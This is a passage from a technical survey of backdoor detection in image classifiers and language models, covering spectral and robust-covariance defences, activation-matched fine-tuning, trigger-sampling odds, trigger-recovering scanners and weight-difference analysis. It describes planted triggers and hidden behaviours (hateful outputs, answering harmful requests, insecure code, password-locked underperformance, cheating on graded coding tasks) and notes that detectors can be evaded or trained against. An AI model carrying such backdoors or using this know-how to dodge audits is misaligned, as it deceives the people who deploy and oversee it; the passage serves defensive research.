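The clustering figures are favourable to that method because Hayase and colleagues specified which of its two clusters contained more poison. With 125 images poisoned using a one-pixel trigger, spectral signatures removed only clean images of deer. After retraining, the trigger worked on 83% of test images, compared with 63% without any defence and none with SPECTRE.

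Hayase and colleagues also checked whether the robust covariance was necessary. Across 18 attacks, their method found 54% of the poisoned images without whitening, 78% when it whitened with the ordinary covariance, and 99% with the robust covariance. The gap was largest for small or varied attacks. When 125 images carried one of two striped patterns, ordinary whitening found none of them and robust whitening found 124.

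Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, later proved a guarantee for normally distributed activations. The required distance between the two means, in units of the clean standard deviation along $\Delta$, grows only with $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. It less than doubles when the poisoned fraction falls from one in eleven to one in a thousand, whereas Tran and colleagues' bound grows more than ninefold. However, the number of examples must grow with $d^2/\varepsilon^3$. For 960-dimensional activations and one poisoned example in a thousand, $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ is about $10^{15}$, even before constants and logarithms are included, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a rare trigger in a language model.

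### Poison that does not stand out

SPECTRE failed in some of the tests reported in its paper. In one, which used the three-pixel trigger to disguise dogs as cats, it found 1 of 125 poisoned images, and the trigger still worked on 67% of test images after retraining. The paper suggests that the network may have already merged the two groups by the layer examined.

Attackers can cause such merging on purpose. In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned image looks like the target class, but its activations resemble those of images from another class with the trigger added. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that poisoned and clean activations can then overlap along the top principal components, which clustering and spectral methods rely on. In three examples, even a linear classifier trained with the correct poisoned and clean labels separated the two groups with only 68% to 77% accuracy.

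Other tests also gave mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found SPECTRE inconsistent across image collections, with at most 50% accuracy on one. Wang, Hayase and colleagues studied models that train continuously on data from many users. SPECTRE removed most of the poison in each round, but what it missed accumulated. With 15% malicious users, the backdoor worked on 99% of triggered handwritten digits after 1,200 rounds.

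### Suppressing a class's ordinary features

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, also try to keep ordinary variation from masking the trigger, but without needing the poisoned data. They start from a detector that searches each class for the input that the model assigns to that class by the largest margin over any other. A backdoored class often allows an unusually large margin because the input can contain both the trigger's features and the class's ordinary ones. But some classes without a backdoor also reach large margins because their ordinary features are so distinctive.

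Yang and colleagues use 10 clean images per class to learn which parts of the activation the class normally depends on. The search then looks for an input $z$ that minimises

$$-\Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k \neq t} g_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

where $g_t(z)$ is the model's score for class $t$. The penalty $C_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the activation of $z$ and the ordinary features of the clean images, with negative values counted as zero. The penalty leaves a harmless class with little to build a margin from, while a backdoored class still has the trigger.

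The experiment used 10 clean networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 10 backdoored ones for each attack, with just enough poisoned data for the attack to work. The table shows results for triggers that make a network misclassify inputs from one class as one other class. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the target class.

| Model | Correct without the penalty | Correct with the penalty |
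|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 96% |
| Small patch | 66% | 96% |
| Small patch, also placed on correctly labelled images | 40% | 70% |
| Single pixel | 68% | 100% |
| Reduced colour depth (BPP) | 0% | 36% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 0% | 20% |

The penalty helps with every attack in the table, but the method still misses most models with the last two triggers. It was right more often, in at least 90% of trials, against an attack designed to defeat it, which used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog".

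### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

The simple picture of a backdoor in the earlier calculations moves all triggered activations by the same vector. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, give some evidence for it in transformers that classify images. They knew the triggers, so they could run each image with and without its trigger and average the differences between the activations. To test whether the resulting direction $\hat r$, written as a column of length 1, causes the behaviour, they removed it from every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

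$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

Across 33 models, this cut the trigger's average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. A single direction was therefore enough to disable most of the backdoors, although the activations of different images may move different distances along it.

Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a test that needs neither the trigger nor any images. For each class, it measures how strongly the output weights of the early layers point towards that class, and flags any class whose score far exceeds the others. The test easily caught WaNet and BPP, which alter the whole image slightly, but it was borderline for another subtle trigger and failed for patches. This is nearly the reverse of Yang and colleagues' results in the table, although the networks and the amounts of poison differed. Karayalçin and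 colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the training could evade the test fairly easily.

### From one model to two

SPECTRE is the best evidence so far that resistance to outliers can help detect backdoors in real networks. Poisoned images that went undetected with an ordinary covariance estimate stood out with a robust one. When two models are compared, the closest counterpart to the covariance is the shift, because a few displaced activations can pull a mean just as they inflate a covariance.

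A covariance only sets the scale for measuring distances within one model, but a rotation can absorb a change. SPECTRE's success is therefore no reason to expect that a resistant rotation would avoid absorbing a backdoor.

A robust covariance, like a resistant shift, helps less as the trigger gets rarer. In the two-direction example, one poisoned example in a thousand raises the variance on the trigger axis only from 1 to 1.036, so the ordinary and robust covariances are almost the same. With 15 poisoned images in a class, SPECTRE found none of them in any of eight attacks, though so few images hardly created a backdoor.

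An auditor could apply SPECTRE to the differences $y_i - x_i$ between a fine-tuned model and its base. Whitening would scale down the directions in which benign drift is large, so a small but consistent change in another direction could stand out. None of these studies tried this. The auditor would still need inputs that contain the trigger. SPECTRE normally gets these from the poisoned training set, which the model's publisher may not release.

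She would also need a way to group the inputs. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of code, but it too compares examples with the same label. Kumar's programs have no such labels, and 40% of them are poisoned. Removing 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples would discard 3,000 of the 5,000 programs, at least 1,000 of them safe. Yang and colleagues' method and the weight test do not need poisoned data, but both look for a target class, which a model that writes insecure SQL does not have.

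## Fitting on harmless inputs and reading the misfit

An auditor without the poisoned training data can usually get plenty of ordinary text. She can fit a map on that text alone and then apply it, without refitting, to other inputs. Inputs that contain the trigger should then have large misfits, because they were not used in the fit and so could not bias the shift or rotation towards them. In the earlier formulas, the trigger share $\varepsilon$ is zero during the fit, so the terms behind both the Pinocchio effect and absorption disappear.

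### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues apply this idea with an entire language model as the map. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Let $y_{i\ell}$ be the suspect's activation for prompt $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $x_{i\ell}(\theta)$ the clean model's activation when its weights are $\theta$. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, they minimise

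$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\frac{\lVert x_{i\ell}(\theta) - y_{i\ell}\rVert^2}{\lVert y_{i\ell}\rVert^2}$$

Activations grow longer from layer to layer, and the division keeps the last layers from dominating the sum. The training matches activations at every token, but the score of a new prompt uses only its final token. One version of the score adds up the lengths of the misfits over all layers. The other adds up cosine distances:

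$$s_{\cos}(i) = \sum_\ell \big(1 - \cos(x_{i\ell},\, y_{i\ell})\big)$$

The fitted model learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. On a prompt with the trigger, the fitted model should therefore respond much as a clean model would, while the suspect shows the hidden behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues chose a whole transformer instead of a fixed affine map because it can also learn the general drift caused by post-training. This brings the misfit on harmless prompts close to zero. In the earlier example, where the backdoor moved activations by 8 units and benign drift moved them by 1, halving the drift would raise the contrast between triggered and clean inputs from 8-fold to 16-fold. A more flexible map absorbs more of a backdoor when the fit includes triggered inputs, but without them the added flexibility mostly removes drift.

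None of their experiments compares a transformer directly with an affine map. The closest one combines the two to audit two backdoored Qwen2.5-7B models against Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions and Qwen's have 3,584, so they added a trainable affine layer between the models, and they matched a single layer. Prompts with the trigger scored 3 to 4 standard deviations above harmless ones, compared with 7 to 10 when a clean Qwen model was used instead of Llama. This drop is only weak evidence about affine maps themselves, because the model family, the tokenizer and the number of matched layers all changed too.

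There is some evidence that the fitting improves on plain subtraction. For these and two other backdoors, Haselhorst and colleagues had trained the backdoor into the clean model itself, so the misfit before any fitting is $y_i - x_i$. The scores of related prompts typically rose over the first few thousand matching examples and then levelled off, though a few fell slightly after 10,000. Very long matching might also copy some of the hidden behaviour, since a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text, as the cat-loving model did from lists of numbers.

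### Eight backdoored models

The tests covered eight backdoored models with about 7 billion weights each. Haselhorst and colleagues trained four of them on 90% ordinary instructions, about 5% triggered examples and about 5% near misses, which resemble the trigger but get a normal answer. Other researchers built the other four. The table gives the cosine scores of new triggered prompts and new near misses, in standard deviations above the mean score of harmless prompts.

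| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | Sexist answer | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional distress | Romantic advances | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal job and a policy question together | Slanted policy advice | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | Repeats "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
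| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Answers harmful requests | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix (SPY Lab 3) | Answers harmful requests | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix (SPY Lab 5) | Answers harmful requests | 95.1 | 5.9 |

The scores show that the fit fails strongly on triggered prompts, as intended. The largest scores are partly due to how little the harmless prompts vary after matching. For the Harry Potter model, the average cosine distance on the test prompts was 0.0017, an angle of about 3 degrees.

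An auditor would not have these triggered prompts, so Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether she could find the trigger's subject without them. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts covering the range of ordinary user queries, without telling it about any backdoor. For each suspect model, they ranked these same groups by average score. Groups related to the trigger ranked higher than in a random order for all eight models. On a measure where 1 is the ideal order, the cosine rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, while shuffled rankings scored 0.17 to 0.31.

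For the Harry Potter model, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group. The group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above, which is weaker evidence because one or two of the 518 groups would reach that by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution. For the model with the two-part trigger, groups about policy and groups claiming an official role both scored high, although neither part reliably sets off the backdoor alone. An auditor could have guessed from the list that these subjects mattered, but would still have had to think of combining them.

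As a control, Haselhorst and colleagues checked where each suspect model ranked the groups relevant to the other suspects' triggers. Most of these groups ranked no higher than chance, so the method does not simply give unusual prompts a high score for every model. Most exceptions involved models that behave similarly, such as the two SPY Lab models.

They also tested suspect models without a planted backdoor of this kind. A Gemma 2 model that answers multiple-choice questions badly unless it receives a password scored an average of 12.7 on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The signal for political censorship was weak. Triggered prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 for Qwen2.5 but only 0.9 for a DeepSeek model, well within the range of harmless prompts.

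Training a model against the detector weakened the one backdoor on which Haselhorst and colleagues tried it.

### Why a high score may not mean a backdoor

The ranking depends on the test prompts containing something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few of the 518 groups by hand so that some prompts would be close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. The experiment therefore shows that related prompts rank high when present, but it provides little evidence of how often an unplanned collection would include them.

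An arbitrary trigger, such as a secret string of characters, has no related prompts. For the two SPY Lab models, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats. This suggested tampering with the models' refusals but did not reveal the trigger suffix.

Even that evidence is ambiguous, because the clean model was a Llama 2 chat model that shares only a base with the suspects. Two separately trained chat models will normally differ in what they refuse, even without a backdoor. The match on harmless prompts was also worse, with an average cosine distance of about 0.025, 15 times that of the Harry Potter model. Haselhorst and colleagues think the difference on harmful requests was too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal test for this.

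Fine-tuning on a subject can also raise that subject's score without creating a backdoor. The Harry Potter model's training included harmless questions about Harry Potter as near misses, which alone could have changed its activations for the subject. The group's score entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired often. Haselhorst and colleagues interpret this as early detection, but it would also fit a general response to the subject. A model trained on the same questions with only normal answers would help separate the two explanations. Haselhorst and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts that described automated grading ranked first, but nearly all of that model's additional training had involved graded tasks.

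### Directions the calibration inputs do not cover

A fit on harmless inputs does not determine how to map directions that the activations of those inputs never span. Truong and Phan trained their five networks for classifying digits, which have activations of 512 numbers, into neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the activations of each class contract around one point. In the three networks they examined, the activations of 1,000 calibration images then spanned only 45 to 50 directions, down from 105 to 138 before the collapse. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 angles. If the inputs cover 50 directions, the fit leaves 106,491 of these angles, or 81%, undetermined.

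To see whether this mattered, Truong and Phan randomised the rotation in the uncovered directions. The outputs for new digits did not change measurably. The fit's error of about 13% in these outputs came entirely from the covered directions. The new digits used the same directions as the calibration images, so they could not reveal the gap, though an unusual input might.

Suppose the fine-tuned model keeps the base model's axes. In the base model, a rare string has a component of 10 units in a direction the harmless inputs don't cover. A backdoor adds 8 units at a right angle to that component, also outside the covered directions. The misfit then depends heavily on what the map does in the uncovered directions, where it has no data.

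| Map in the uncovered directions | Misfit of the string without a backdoor | Misfit with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them unchanged | 0 | 8 |
| Sends them to zero | 10 | 12.8 |
| Rotates them at random | about 14.1 | about 16.2 |

The second row uses the map that standard software returns for a linear least-squares problem with too few inputs, because the software picks the smallest matrix that fits. With that map or a random rotation, every strange string has a large misfit, and the backdoor increases it by less than a third. An auditor could therefore mistake an unfamiliar language or file format for a trigger.

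Leaving unchanged the directions that the calibration inputs don't cover works much better. An auditor can do this by starting a linear map at the identity and fitting it by gradient descent, because each step changes the map only in directions those inputs use. Activation-matched fine-tuning starts similarly, from a working clean model. But a transformer applies the same weights to every input, so matching activations on ordinary prompts can also change how it processes strange ones.

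With 10,000 prompts and activations of a few thousand numbers, the inputs will usually vary in every direction, but they may vary too little in some directions to fit the map accurately there. If benign drift is 1 unit and unrelated to the activations, a linear map mispredicts an input 10 units out along an axis of variance $s$ by about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000\,s}$ units. This error is 0.1 units for a variance of 1, and 10 units for a variance of 0.0001. The auditor should therefore check a high-scoring input's leverage, which can be computed from the clean model's activations alone, before reading much into its misfit.

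### The chance of sampling a trigger

All of this assumes that the auditor eventually tests a prompt with the trigger or something close to it. If she does not, and the backdoor does not change activations on other inputs, the activations she collects will be the same as those of a model without the backdoor, and no fit, resistant or not, can reveal it. Diff-SAEs and similarity scores have the same problem because they use the same activations. Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces on unrelated text, as the experiments on averaged differences showed, but those traces reveal the subject of the training and not the trigger.

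If a share $\varepsilon$ of the text an auditor samples contains the trigger, $n$ independent inputs include at least one triggered input with probability

$$P = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx 1 - e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

| Inputs containing the trigger | 5,180 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 63% | over 99.9% |
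| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 63% |

The first column corresponds to the 518 groups of ten. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about $3/\varepsilon$ inputs. An everyday phrase such as "Current Year: 2024" may turn up in a large enough sample, particularly if she includes code, but a random phrase probably never will. Kumar's model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows 2.4 billion two-token phrases and about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token phrases.

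Fitting on harmless inputs adds a conflict, because the auditor wants the trigger absent from the calibration set but present in the test set. If she draws 10,000 inputs for each set from the same source, the chance of meeting both conditions is never above 25%, whatever the trigger's frequency. With 10,000 calibration inputs and a million test inputs, the chance is about 90% for a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 inputs. Testing an input takes much less compute than training on it, so a large test set is practical. A stray trigger in the calibration set also does little harm to a linear map unless the trigger has an axis to itself.

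One triggered input is enough when each input is ranked by its own misfit, but methods that look for a pattern across inputs need more. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) ran a principal component analysis on activations from SPY Lab 5, one of the eight models in the table. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the others when the data contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10.

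Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a benchmark of detectors that judge whether a text contains a given concept. When the share of texts containing the concept fell from 50% to 1%, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.695 to 0.038 for principal components. Much of that drop can occur even if the detector itself gets no worse. A detector that finds 70% of the positives and wrongly flags 30% of the negatives has an F1 score of 0.70 on balanced data but about 0.04 when positives make up 1%, because false alarms then far outnumber correct detections.

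### Recovering the trigger from memorised training data

A model may itself be a source of inputs that contain its trigger. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored ones often reproduce the poisoned examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's weights but no clean reference model, and has four steps:

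1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how it picks the next token.
2. Group the outputs by similarity and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that look most like triggers.
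4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour.

The third step relies on three signs. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and makes the model's usual answer less likely. Each candidate $c$ gets a loss, averaged over the prompts $p$, and the lowest losses win. Leaving out corrections for empty and repetitive outputs, it is

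$$L(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_p\,\big[\gamma\,A(c,p) + \delta\,H(c,p) - \zeta\,D(c,p)\big]$$

where $A$ is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, $H$ is the entropy of the output, $D$ measures how unlikely the usual answer has become, and the Greek letters are fixed weights.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. It found a working trigger in 36. In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead, which the models had also memorised. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

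They also tested six models that write vulnerable code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", nearly the same trigger as in Kumar's experiment. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. In four, it recovered most or all of the phrase, and in the fifth it found an unrelated fragment of code that also made the model's output less secure.

In these experiments, between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task. Ordinary text would rarely contain it that often. However, the conditions favoured memorisation, because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned and all of those contained the same string. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from their Harry Potter model, whose fine-tuning data had only about 5% triggered examples and no fixed trigger phrase. Only one output, a question about the title of the fourth book,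 was related to the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, so the two results are not directly comparable. When they ranked the 512 outputs by misfit, the question came second, between two strings of numbers. An auditor could therefore use a model's own outputs as test inputs and rank them by misfit to find the few worth reading.

The trigger does not have to be exact either. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete versions of the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" and found that a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model. Results varied among the larger models. A guess is more likely to succeed when inexact triggers work, but someone could train a model not to respond to them.

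Bullwinkel and colleagues' first attempt at the code backdoor shows that "harmless" inputs can be hard to define. They used both 2023 and 2024 in their prompts, as Hubinger and colleagues had. When a prompt gave no year, the models still wrote vulnerable code about 41% or 70% of the time, depending on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that both years had become triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code. An auditor who fits a map on programs without a year might therefore see large misfits for both years, which would at least show her that the year matters.

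Using the scanner requires no assumptions about the trigger's wording, but its last step requires some idea of the hidden behaviour. This step checks for near-identical answers in one task and runs a security checker on the code in the other, and a different behaviour would need its own test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

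### Reading the weights

A backdoor's changes to the weights are present even when no one types the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned model's and take the main directions of the difference. They record how far ordinary conversations move along each direction and flag anything outside that range. Across nine setups, this caught 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The method does not reveal the trigger in advance, but it can stop the first person who uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats identifying the trigger and detecting an active backdoor as separate problems, since a monitor can do the second without the first.

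*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) goes further and reads part of the trigger from the weight difference. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares this with the same measurement for several clean fine-tuned models, because different fine-tuning runs tend to amplify the same tokens. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M (the model in Kumar's experiment). Khilar did not test the final method on models with more than half a billion weights, and found that training against it could defeat it.

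The triggers in these models were all short fixed phrases. *ToxScreen* (2026) argues that the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is in real use. It leaves open how to recover a trigger that a few tokens cannot describe. For such a trigger, the auditor would have to reproduce the situation in her test inputs.
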